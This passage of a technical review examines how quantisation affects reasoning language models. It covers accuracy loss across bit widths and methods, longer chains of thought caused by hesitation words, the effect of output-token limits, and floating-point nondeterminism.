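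The Phi-4 averages deserve little weight. The model scored 0% on LiveCodeBench, which Lian and colleagues attribute to a format mismatch, and in BF16 it scored only 44% on GSM8K's school problems but 73% on an AIME. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.3% on GSM8K for the closely related Phi-4-Reasoning. The checking program probably rejected many correct answers because of their layout. If so, a quantised copy can gain or lose points by formatting its answers differently. The LiveCodeBench scores for Qwen3-4B also look doubtful. They rise from 15% in BF16 to 34% with 3-bit ParoQuant, while *CodeQuant2* reports 75.8% for the 4-billion-parameter thinking model in BF16.

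### Method and calibration text

The best-supported finding in this literature is that models lose more accuracy when quantised to fewer bits, and the drop from 4 bits to 3 is usually much larger than the drop from 8 to 4. The choice of quantisation method can matter as much as the number of bits, and round-to-nearest is the clearest example. When Lv and colleagues quantised an earlier Qwen3-4B to 3 bits, it averaged 2.6% with round-to-nearest, 51.8% with AWQ and 55.0% with GPTQ, compared with 70.6% in BF16.

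Neither GPTQ nor AWQ is consistently better. In the seven-model comparison, GPTQ did better on four models and AWQ on three, at both 4 bits and 3 bits. Some of the margins at 3 bits were very large, in both directions. AWQ beat GPTQ by 13.6 points on the distilled Llama 8B, and GPTQ beat AWQ by 21.4 points on Lian and colleagues' small Qwen3 model.

Calibration text accounts for some of this. Lian and colleagues made 3-bit GPTQ copies of Qwen3-4B with five different calibration texts. Average accuracy was 28% with Wikipedia articles and 65% with mathematical reasoning that the BF16 model had written. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on their 1.5B model, 9.8 points for GPTQ and 1.8 for AWQ. In their main comparison, they calibrated GPTQ on the models' own reasoning and AWQ on general text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

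The grouping of weights matters too. ParoQuant at 4 bits scored 80.0% on AIME 2025 in Lian and colleagues' test. Liu, Yin and colleagues also ran it with 4-bit weights on the small Qwen3 thinking model and got 28.3%, against 68.8% in BF16. They rounded the activations to 8 bits and gave each whole row of weights one scale, where Lian and colleagues used groups of 128. They ran ParoQuant as a baseline for their own method, outside the weight-only setting it was built for.

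The CodeQuant2 paper, from November 2026, reports large gains in accuracy with 4-bit activations. On AIME 2026, whose questions are newer than the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 70.8% in BF16. With 4-bit weights and activations, it scored 0% under QuaRot, 36.7% under the first version of CodeQuant and 61.3% under CodeQuant2. With 8-bit activations, CodeQuant2 reached 69.2%. CodeQuant2 replaces evenly spaced levels with levels fitted to each row of weights, and it calibrates on the first 256 tokens of reasoning, where the activations fluctuate most. All the models tested date from 2025, so the paper doesn't show whether the method works as well on models from late 2026. It also doesn't show whether other researchers would get similar results.

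### Model size

Larger models of the same family usually lose less accuracy. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) quantised four Qwen2.5 models to 4-bit weights with AWQ and tested them on the MATH benchmark. The model with 0.5 billion parameters lost 67% of its score, the 1.5B model 41%, the 3B model 12% and the 7B model 4%. Larger models also lost less among their three Llama models, though the differences were smaller. The distilled Qwen models in Liu and colleagues' table show the same pattern at 3 bits, except that the 32B model lost slightly more than the 14B. With 4-bit weights, their losses are small and show no consistent relation to model size. Davidsson and Nugues also found that larger models were more resilient to aggressive quantisation in tests of eight older models, bringing the total across these studies to 19 models.

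Larger models don't always lose less accuracy than smaller ones from a different family. At 3 bits, the distilled Llama 70B lost 7.2 points under its better method, more than the distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also compared Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models distilled on the same data. On AIME-120, Qwen lost less than Llama with 3-bit weights (15.0 points against 19.2) but more with 4-bit weights, activations and cache (20.0 against 11.7). They suggest differences in pretraining as a possible reason, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm it.

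The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost little accuracy when quantised in Lian and colleagues' tests, even though it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. This suggests the total number of parameters matters more than the number in use, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one mixture-of-experts model.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and general knowledge

An average over benchmarks can hide most of the damage. When Liu and colleagues quantised QwQ-32B to 3 bits with AWQ, its average fell by 5.2 points, and nearly all of that came from two of the five benchmarks:

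| Benchmark | BF16 | 3-bit AWQ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 73.3 | 58.3 | -15.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.8 | 53.0 | -7.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.6 | 61.1 | -2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0 | 95.6 | -0.4 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 95.9 | -0.4 |

Someone who had tested this copy only on MATH-500 would have called it lossless. Liu and colleagues conclude that quantisation hurts more on harder tasks, and they find the same pattern across the five difficulty levels within MATH-500. Point losses can hide this pattern in weak models, because a model with a low score has few points to lose. Their 1.5B model at 3 bits with AWQ dropped 18 points on AIME-120, 36 on MATH-500 and 19 on GSM8K, so the loss seems largest on MATH-500, the benchmark of middle difficulty. As a share of the original score, the losses are 85%, 42% and 22%, which do increase with difficulty. Hard problems also have longer solutions,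 and these comparisons don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Quantisation may harm multi-step tool use even more. Lian and colleagues tested both Qwen3 models on a benchmark that requires calling software functions over several turns of a conversation. With 4-bit GPTQ, the small model fell from 52.1% to 50.9% and the large one from 55.9% to 54.1%. At 3 bits, they fell to 31.4% and 47.3%. The large model's loss at 3 bits was 8.6 points, compared with only 0.1 points on the six reasoning benchmarks using the same method.

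Quantisation changes scores on general benchmarks much less than on reasoning benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B with 3-bit AWQ, the reasoning average fell by 26.8 points, while the average over two commonsense tests and one knowledge test fell by 3.3. With 4-bit round-to-nearest, the reasoning average fell by 11.3 points and the general average rose by 1.7. Lv and colleagues saw the same pattern in the distilled Qwen 1.5B with 3-bit GPTQ, which lost about 12 points on AIME-120 and 13 on MATH-500 but only 1 and 3 on two commonsense tests. Part of the difference comes from the test format. Guessing scores 50% on a two-option question, so a damaged model has less room to fall. Multiple-choice tests that need little or no written reasoning also give rounding errors fewer chances to cause a wrong answer. A good general score is therefore weak evidence that a quantised model can still reason.

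### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning lose more accuracy when quantised than distilled models do. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120, while the distilled Qwen 32B lost 10. They speculate that distilled models learn more general reasoning from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning produces specialised behaviour that small disturbances can disrupt.

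Their own results with other methods don't support this consistently.

| Precision and method | QwQ-32B | Distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | -1.6 | -0.8 |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | -0.1 | -1.8 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | -5.2 | -3.2 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | -2.2 | -4.8 |
| W4A4KV4, QuaRot | -7.1 | -4.8 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | -0.8 | -2.3 |

The figures are changes in the average score across five benchmarks. QwQ lost more in three rows and less in the other three, so which model loses more depends on the method. Even a consistent gap would have been hard to interpret, because the models differ in more than one way and the comparison includes only one model of each kind. The claim is best treated as a guess for now.

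### GGUF files

The evidence on GGUF files is thinner. Kurt made 13 of them from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that isn't a reasoning model, and published the results in January 2026. The most relevant of his five benchmarks is GSM8K:

| File | GSM8K | Five-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| F16 | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| Q5_K_M | 78.5 | 69.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| Q4_K_S | 77.3 | 69.2 |
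| Q4_0 | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| Q3_K_L | 74.1 | 68.8 |
| Q3_K_M | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.3 | 65.5 |

The 4-bit K-quants stay within half a point of the original on both measures, the legacy Q4_0 loses about 2 points on GSM8K, and the smallest 3-bit file loses 9. Three of the 5-bit files have the same perplexity, 7.43, but score 79.1, 78.5 and 75.7 on GSM8K, so perplexity alone would not have shown some of the variation. Since GSM8K is among the easiest tests in use for reasoning models, the same files would probably lose at least this much on AIME.

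Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, tested four more recent models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 9, 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters. He ran each file in llama.cpp on 750 to 998 questions from LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. He concludes that 4-bit files are very safe overall, that 3-bit files are not always good enough, and that people should avoid 2-bit files of every model except the largest, which lost little accuracy even at roughly 2 bits. MATH-500 scores stayed roughly stable down to 2 bits, so he uses that benchmark only as a quick first check. A copy that drops more than 3% there is almost certainly broken, but one that passes may still be much worse on harder questions. The publishers have updated several of the files since he tested them.

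Davidsson and Nugues report that most of their models kept acceptable accuracy at Q2_K, a nominally 2-bit format. They compared against 8-bit copies, on tasks with short or multiple-choice answers, and allowed at most 2,048 tokens of output. Q2_K files also use more than 2 bits per weight. Their Llama 3 8B file takes 3.2 GB, or about 3.2 bits per weight. Lv and colleagues' 2-bit GPTQ copies used groups of 128 and stayed much closer to 2 bits in the quantised layers. In their tests, the average score for Qwen3-4B fell from 70.6% to 6.2%.

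### "Nearly lossless" and "hurts reasoning"

In March 2025 the software company Red Hat released quantised versions of the six distilled DeepSeek models and reported that they kept nearly all of their accuracy. It tested them on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond with 20 answers per question, far more than the other studies. Red Hat was evaluating its own product, but the larger number of answers makes its averages steadier than most. It measured recovery, which is the quantised model's score as a percentage of the original's. With 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, recovery was close to 100%. With 8-bit integers, it was about 99%, or 97% for the 1.5B model. With 4-bit weights, it was at least 97% for models from 7B upwards and about 94% for the 1.5B model.

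Li and colleagues, by contrast, warn that quantisation can markedly impair mathematical reasoning, with drops of up to 69.81%. That figure is also a relative drop, from a 0.5-billion-parameter model whose MATH score fell 16.7 points, from 24.0% to 7.2%, with 4-bit GPTQ.

How large the loss appears depends on the measure. If a model falls from 90% to 85%, it has lost 5 points and kept 94% of its original accuracy (its recovery), but it now makes 15 errors per hundred questions instead of 10. Marie reports results as the increase in errors, which in this example is 50%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily misjudge the loss.

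Bit width explains another part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also tested 8-bit SmoothQuant, and every model lost less than 1% of its MATH score. The two sides therefore agree on 8-bit quantisation, at least outside AIME.

The two studies also differ in model size. Four of the six models Red Hat tested have 8 billion parameters or more, and the smallest has 1.5 billion. Five of the seven that Li and colleagues tested have 3 billion or fewer. Their Qwen2.5-7B kept 96% of its MATH score when quantised to 4 bits, close to Red Hat's figure for models of that size.

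The choice of task also makes the reported losses larger. Li and colleagues included AIME, where their models solved very few problems even before quantisation. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 10% to 1.1%, or from nine correct answers to one on their set of 90 problems, which they list as a relative drop of 88.9%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from three correct answers to none, a drop of 100%.

Some of the disagreement remains. At 1.5 billion parameters and 4 bits, Red Hat's model kept about 94% of its average score, and Liu and colleagues' results for the distilled 1.5B model are close to that. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept 59% of its MATH score with AWQ and 71% with GPTQ. Li and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-following models, which write short solutions and may have fewer chances to correct a mistake. Before testing, they also fine-tuned both the originals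 and the quantised copies to write solutions in numbered steps, using a different technique for each, which may have widened the gap. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, but neither applies to someone running an off-the-shelf 4-bit copy of a reasoning model, so the Red Hat and Liu figures are the better guide for that person.

The step format let Li and colleagues examine where solutions went wrong. Five language models labelled the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and human annotators handled disputed cases. When the full-precision models failed, 60% of first errors were conceptual, meaning the model had misunderstood the problem. On problems that only the quantised copies got wrong, a larger share of first errors were mistakes in applying a method or in arithmetic. These errors tended to come early, and later steps built on them.

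### What further training recovers

Quantisation-aware training can recover part of the accuracy lost with 3-bit weights. Lv and colleagues started from copies of the model quantised with GPTQ, trained them to match the original model's probabilities on mathematics problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. Their scores are averages over the same five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, with three runs each.

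| Model | BF16 | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit, trained | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1 | 12.6 | 31.7 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 5.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 6.2 | 41.9 |

At 3 bits, the training recovered about half of the loss on the two larger models and two thirds on the smallest. The 2-bit averages make the recovery look broader than it was. The trained 2-bit copy of Qwen3-4B solved 78% of MATH-500, but it scored 25% on GPQA-Diamond, the score expected from guessing, and 0% on LiveCodeBench. It was trained only on mathematics, and most of the recovery was in that subject.

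Lian and colleagues trained 3-bit Qwen3-4B with a different method, and it averaged 68%, compared with 65% for the best GPTQ version and 73% for BF16. In both results, the trained 3-bit model scores about 5 to 8 points below BF16. Ordinary 4-bit quantisation usually loses less accuracy without any training, so training a 3-bit model makes sense mainly when a 4-bit model won't fit in memory.

Li and colleagues describe a repair for 4-bit models that takes much less compute. They cut off each wrong solution at its first faulty step, had a larger model finish it correctly, and trained the quantised copy to prefer the corrected version. They report that training on 332 examples for a few minutes on one graphics card brought accuracy back to near the original's. This is hard to confirm from their detailed scores. The best version of the training brought an AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B to 38.4% on MATH-500,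 while the unquantised model had scored 63.3% on the full MATH benchmark.

### Safety behaviour

These accuracy scores do not measure whether a quantised reasoning model still refuses dangerous requests or admits when it is unsure. Liu, Yin and colleagues say that quantisation may cause unreliable and overconfident answers, but that they did not test for these or for changes in other behaviour that models learn late in training.

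The closest that the studies above come to measuring safety is Kurt's use of TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 54.8%, and the 13 quantised files scored between 52.7% and 55.0%. This is mild evidence that quantisation preserves truthfulness in one older model without long reasoning, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusals. Quantisation could also preserve accuracy while reducing safety, because a quantiser calibrated on mathematics protects the weights that the model uses for mathematics and does not specifically protect those that matter only when a user asks for something harmful.

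Marie tested the two most popular "abliterated" GGUF versions of Qwen3.5 9B, which their makers had edited to stop the model refusing requests. Even at 6 bits, both scored well below a 4-bit version of the unedited model.

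## Why quantised models reason longer and lose answers they had found

Rounding errors in a model's weights carry through to its logits and occasionally change which token it writes next. Many of these changes are harmless, such as "so" in place of "then", but others make the model go back over work it had already finished.

Suppose a model has worked out an answer and is equally likely to end its reasoning or to write "wait" and go through the solution again. If those odds hold after every pass, it makes two passes on average. If rounding raises the logit of "wait" by 1, the probability of another pass rises from 50% to 73%, and the average rises to 3.7 passes. Each extra pass uses tokens and gives the model another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Real chains of thought are less regular, but a small error repeated at each possible stopping point can make them much longer.

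### Right answers that never became final answers

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) measured the length and accuracy of quantised models' reasoning. They tested QwQ-32B and four of the distilled DeepSeek models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The smallest model, the distilled Qwen 1.5B, changed most. With 3-bit AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ, it scored 71.6% and wrote 6,800 tokens.

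They then sorted this model's wrong answers into four categories. "Overthinking" covers chains that reach the right answer but don't give it as the final one. The other three are logical errors, arithmetic errors, and a mixed category for formatting, invented conditions and anything else. The researchers labelled some answers by hand, adjusted a prompt until OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with their labels more than 95% of the time, and had GPT-5 label the rest.

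| Version of the 1.5B model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Right answer reached, then dropped | Share of wrong answers | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 72 | 19 | 26% | 53 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% | 103 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% | 104 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% | 126 |

In one example, the task is to write the largest eight-digit base-2 number in base 10. The BF16 model answers 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also works out 255, then writes "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?", tries other readings and never finishes.

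Dropped answers make up half of the errors only with 3-bit AWQ. With GPTQ, dropped answers doubled, but so did other errors, so the share of dropped answers hardly changed. Meta AI's *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a web summary of the paper, reports that logical and arithmetic errors stayed roughly constant. If so, most of the increase in the last column came from the mixed category, which probably includes chains that broke down before reaching any answer.

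The word "reached" is also too strong, because the prompt told GPT-5 to choose overthinking if the right answer appeared anywhere in the chain. A chain of 23,000 tokens can contain many candidate answers, and the right one may be among them even if the model had no good reason to prefer it. In that case, longer chains alone would raise the overthinking count.

Estimates of how often models lose a correct answer depend heavily on how that loss is defined. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that a 16-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters turned an early correct answer into a wrong final one on 9 of 262 harder problems, or about 11% of its wrong answers. That is less than half the BF16 share in the table. In *ARBOR* (2026), between a sixth and a third of failing chains contained a correct solution.

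Lotfi and colleagues analysed errors only in this one small model, so the table can't show whether a 32-billion-parameter model loses answers in the same way. They repeated the analysis on GSM8K, where 197 of the 3-bit AWQ copy's roughly 480 errors were dropped answers.

### Where the two versions disagree

To find out where the extra reasoning starts, Lotfi and colleagues gave the BF16 and 3-bit AWQ versions the same question and the same text so far, and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

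$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the BF16 model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the quantised copy's. For each token in the vocabulary, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms using the BF16 probabilities as weights. The result is zero if the two versions agree exactly, and it grows as the copy gives less probability to tokens that the original favours.

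The same error in a logit changes the token probabilities far more when the model is uncertain. In the earlier three-token example, the logits were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0. If rounding raises the second logit by 0.5, the second token's probability rises from 34.8% to 46.8%, and the divergence is 0.030. If the first logit were 8.0, the same error would raise the second token's probability only from 0.15% to 0.25%. The divergence would be 0.0002, more than a hundred times smaller.

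Divergence rose almost in step with the BF16 model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over different tokens. The rank correlation between them was 0.92, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Average divergence was highest where the copy next wrote words such as "wait", "but", "alternatively", "if" and "maybe", and lowest where it wrote digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols. In both the 1.5B model and QwQ-32B, hesitation words were also two to four times as likely to be among the model's top twenty candidates at uncertain positions as elsewhere.

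Much of the correlation follows from the softmax function, as the worked example shows, and almost any disturbance to the logits should produce it. Lotfi and colleagues expect that other ways of compressing a model could have a similar effect. A high KL divergence at "wait" also doesn't show whether the copy writes the word more or less often than the original. The evidence for "more often" comes from counting tokens, with high-divergence tokens 0.57 times as frequent as low-divergence ones in the BF16 chains and 1.15 times as frequent in the 3-bit AWQ chains. But a copy stuck in a loop of "wait" and "but" would produce the same count, whatever had started the loop.

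Mathematical tokens can also go wrong, even though their average divergence is low. Liu and colleagues show a solution by an MXFP4 copy of the distilled 32B model to a problem about the angle between three points. The copy writes one coordinate as -1 instead of -2, which leads it to an answer of 126 degrees instead of 120. When it checks its work, it marks the wrong values "Correct".

This kind of slip is closer to the mistakes in method and arithmetic that Li and colleagues found in quantised instruction-following models. Those models write short solutions and have little opportunity to revisit a finished one, so both accounts of quantisation damage may be right for the models they cover.

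### Making hesitation words less likely

If hesitation words cause the extra length, suppressing them should shorten the reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues chose 50 tokens by hand, including "wait", "but", "perhaps" and "reconsider", and subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from their logits at every step:

$$z'(v) = \begin{cases} z(v) - \lambda & \text{if } v \text{ is on the list} \\ z(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

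Each of eight logit penalties between 0.5 and 4 shortened the reasoning chains, by 12% to 23%, while accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. These results are averages over six quantised versions of the 1.5B model and five benchmarks. Raising the same logits instead of lowering them made the chains up to 445% longer and sharply reduced accuracy.

On MATH-500, the penalty cut the 3-bit AWQ copy's dropped answers from 139 to 58. The copy's other errors rose from 126 to 136, and its score rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. The penalty therefore recovered 14.2 of the 38.6 points lost to quantisation, so hesitation seems to explain a substantial part of this copy's loss, but probably not most of it.

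The researchers ran the same test with other lists of 50 tokens as controls. Penalising random tokens changed almost nothing. Penalising the tokens with the lowest divergence made the chains up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%. The random list is a weak control because it contains tokens such as "goalie", "preseason" and "REUTERS", which seldom appear in a mathematics solution, so penalising them could hardly have had an effect. The low-divergence list is also a weak control because it contains the marker that closes the reasoning and the one that ends the text. Penalising those would lengthen a chain even if the mathematical symbols on the list had no effect.

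A list of the 50 tokens with the highest divergence makes a better comparison. Penalising these tokens also shortened the reasoning, but larger penalties reduced accuracy, perhaps because the list includes words such as "so" and "therefore" that help a model reach a conclusion. Only five words appear on both this list and the hand-picked list. The benefit seems to come from suppressing hesitation in particular, and high divergence alone is a poor guide to which words to suppress.

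The penalty also shortened the BF16 models' reasoning by 6% to 10%. For the distilled 14B model and QwQ-32B, it shortened the BF16 version's reasoning at least as much as any quantised copy's. Hesitation words evidently affect the length of reasoning in all five models, but there is much evidence that quantisation worsens the hesitation only in the smaller ones. The accuracy gains reported for individual models are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of the eight penalties using the same questions on which they measured the gains. Meta AI presents the penalty as a way to test the explanation and doesn't propose it for everyday use.

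### How much longer the reasoning gets

Lian and colleagues call the increase in reasoning length token inflation and measure it with a ratio. If $\bar{\ell}$ is the average number of reasoning tokens per question, $M_q$ the quantised model and $M$ the BF16 model, the ratio on one benchmark is

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{\bar{\ell}(M_q) - \bar{\ell}(M)}{\bar{\ell}(M)} \times 100\%.$$

They average it over six reasoning benchmarks.

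| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | Qwen3-30B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | +42.5% | – | +43.0% | – |
| AWQ | +8.2% | +276.1% | +14.4% | +32.8% |
| GPTQ | +12.0% | +48.7% | +3.7% | +19.0% |
| HQQ | +6.0% | +292.1% | +3.9% | +60.1% |
| ParoQuant | +4.7% | +24.5% | – | – |

Apart from round-to-nearest, the 4-bit methods lengthen chains by between 4% and 14%. The two averages above 270% would both be about 140% without the programming benchmark MBPP, on which the HQQ copy's average chain grew from 4,700 to 54,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, where the original model already wrote 21,300 tokens per question, the same two copies wrote 45% and 22% more.

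A quantised model can also reason for longer without losing accuracy. The 4-bit round-to-nearest copy of Qwen3-30B wrote 43% more than the original and scored slightly higher on these benchmarks, so accuracy scores alone would not reveal the longer reasoning.

Part of the extra text is repetition. Lian and colleagues split the chains into steps and counted how many had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the same chain. On MBPP, the 3-bit GPTQ copies of both models usually wrote more steps than the originals and repeated more of them. The chains also lengthened more on questions that the BF16 model had answered correctly, which suggests that the extra length doesn't come only from failed attempts. Selection may explain some of this difference. If a model's right answers tend to come from its shorter chains, then selecting the questions it got right favours chains that happened to be short, and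 almost any second attempt would look longer.

Liu and colleagues found that output length depended on how heavily the models were quantised. Lengths closely matched BF16 with 4-bit weights, with a 4-bit cache, and with 8 bits throughout. With 3-bit weights, or 4 bits throughout, outputs tended to be longer, especially for the 1.5B model. Liu and colleagues' claim in their abstract that quantised models do not produce longer outputs seems to contradict the findings above, but it holds only for mild quantisation.

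Lotfi and colleagues measured many of the same models and got consistent results. The table shows the change in average reasoning length over five benchmarks.

| Model | BF16 tokens | W8A8KV8 | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 11,248 | +2% | +16% | +10% | +149% | +34% | +34% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 8,988 | -1% | +4% | +7% | +23% | +22% | +55% |
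| Distilled Qwen 14B | 8,502 | -4% | -2% | -4% | +14% | -3% | -1% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 9,551 | -1% | +4% | -1% | +5% | +33% | +6% |
| QwQ-32B | 9,947 | – | +5% | +2% | +6% | +3% | – |

Across the 28 quantised copies, larger accuracy losses tended to go with larger increases in reasoning length (a rank correlation of -0.73 between the changes in accuracy and length). But longer reasoning can't be the main reason for some of the losses. The distilled Llama 8B lost 14.5 points with 3-bit AWQ while its reasoning grew by only 5%, and the distilled 14B model lost 5.3 points with 3-bit GPTQ while its reasoning became slightly shorter.

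### What the extra tokens cost

A quantised copy writes each token faster, but it saves time only if it doesn't write too many more of them. At 1.2 times the speed, writing 20% more tokens cancels the gain. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to finish the BBH questions in BF16 and 292 seconds in 4-bit, although the 4-bit software produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second in a separate speed test. Their 4-bit GPTQ copy wrote 28% more reasoning on BBH, which is enough to account for the missing speedup.

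Some ways of shortening the reasoning lower accuracy. Prompting a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps cut its reasoning on MBPP by 30%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Calibrating 3-bit GPTQ on mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia articles shortened the average chain from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000 and also raised accuracy. Quantisation-aware training reduced the average to 9,500, close to the BF16 model's 8,500.

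### Loops at 2 bits

At 2 bits, many reasoning chains reach the token limit before they finish. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, tested 2-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to 17.2%. About 90% of its chains contained a loop, in which the same passage repeated, and 93% reached the limit. The larger model's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 65.0%, with loops in 18% of its chains and 13% reaching the limit.

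They distinguish loops that begin before the model has given any answer from loops that begin after one, when it keeps checking or restating the answer instead of stopping. Both kinds became more common at 2 bits. The second kind includes loops that follow wrong answers as well as right ones, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the dropped answers that Lotfi and colleagues counted.

Alimaskina and colleagues tested a fix that stopped the model when any run of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within the last 1,024. They then used the answer the model had already given or, if it hadn't given one, ran the question again on the 16-bit model. This raised the 2-bit 8B model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%. Some of the right answers came from the 16-bit model, so the increase doesn't show how many the 2-bit model had found.

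Some 2-bit losses involve almost no looping. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test, the 32B model lost 11 points although it finished its reasoning properly 98% of the time.

Decoding settings affect looping too. Greedy decoding raised the share of looping chains in the 2-bit 32B model's MATH-500 answers from 18% to 29%. Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their largest inflation figures may be higher than a user would see at the recommended temperature.

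The damage at 2 bits also depends on the quantisation method and the model. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced short groups of weights with entries from a learned list, called a codebook, instead of rounding each weight separately. On generation tasks such as reasoning and coding, the 2-bit copies kept on average 51% of the BF16 score for Phi-4-mini, 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

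### When the output limit turns length into errors

When output is limited, longer reasoning can cause a wrong answer even if the reasoning is sound. Suppose a quantised copy needs 30% more tokens than the original on every question, and the limit is 32,768. If the original solves a question in 20,000 tokens, the copy needs 26,000, and both finish. If the original needs 27,000, the copy needs 35,100, and the software cuts it off. The copy therefore loses every question that the original solves in between about 25,200 and 32,768 tokens, even if it reasons just as well. A higher limit would have removed this measured loss of accuracy.

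Lian and colleagues allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per step in their tool-use tests. With 3-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-4B produced 14% more reasoning in total and its score fell by 21 points. The token limit may have caused some of that drop, but the published totals don't show how many steps reached it.

A higher token limit helps only if the copy is still making progress, and the most heavily damaged copies often aren't. In the tests by Lotfi and colleagues, the 1.5B model with 3-bit AWQ averaged 38,800 tokens on LiveCodeBench, so their limit must have been higher than the 32,768 that Liu and colleagues used. The higher limit didn't visibly improve the model's scores, which were 4.5% on LiveCodeBench and 47.0% on MATH-500, compared with 4.9% and 48.8% under the lower limit.

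A low token limit can make quantisation look less harmful than it is. Alimaskina and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model became more accurate, while the 2-bit version produced much longer reasoning with almost no gain in accuracy. The gap between them was smallest at the lowest limit because that limit cut off sound solutions by the 16-bit model.

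The token limit probably matters most when a quantised copy reasons well but at 10% to 40% greater length than the original, and is tested with a limit of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Many people with a single graphics card are in this situation, which none of these studies measured. An evaluator can check for the problem by counting how many answers the limit cut off in each version. If the copy has many more than the original, rerunning those questions with a higher limit will show how many it can still solve.

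## Why the same model answers differently on different machines and services

The same model and prompt often produce different text from one run to another, even with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. The logits change slightly with the batch size and the type and number of GPUs. Over a long answer, one of these small changes usually causes the model to choose a different token, and the texts differ from that point on.

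Both quantised and unquantised models can answer differently on different machines and services, so some differences between a quantised copy and its reference may not be caused by quantisation.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer rounds the result of every addition to a number that its format can store, so the order of the additions can change the total. BF16 has only eight significant binary digits, and the next number it can store after 1.0 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then makes 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is closer to 1.0078 than to 1.0. If the computer starts with 1.0 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary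 digits, both orders give the same result.

A graphics card adds up thousands of products to get a single number in a layer's output. To save time, it often splits them into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the subtotals. In BF16, adding 1.0 + 0.003 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right gives 1.0, because each step rounds back to 1.0. Adding the same numbers in two blocks of two gives subtotals of 1.0 and 0.006, which add up to 1.0078 after rounding. Graphics cards usually keep more digits while adding and round to BF16 afterwards, so most differences are smaller, but a model does billions of additions for every token.

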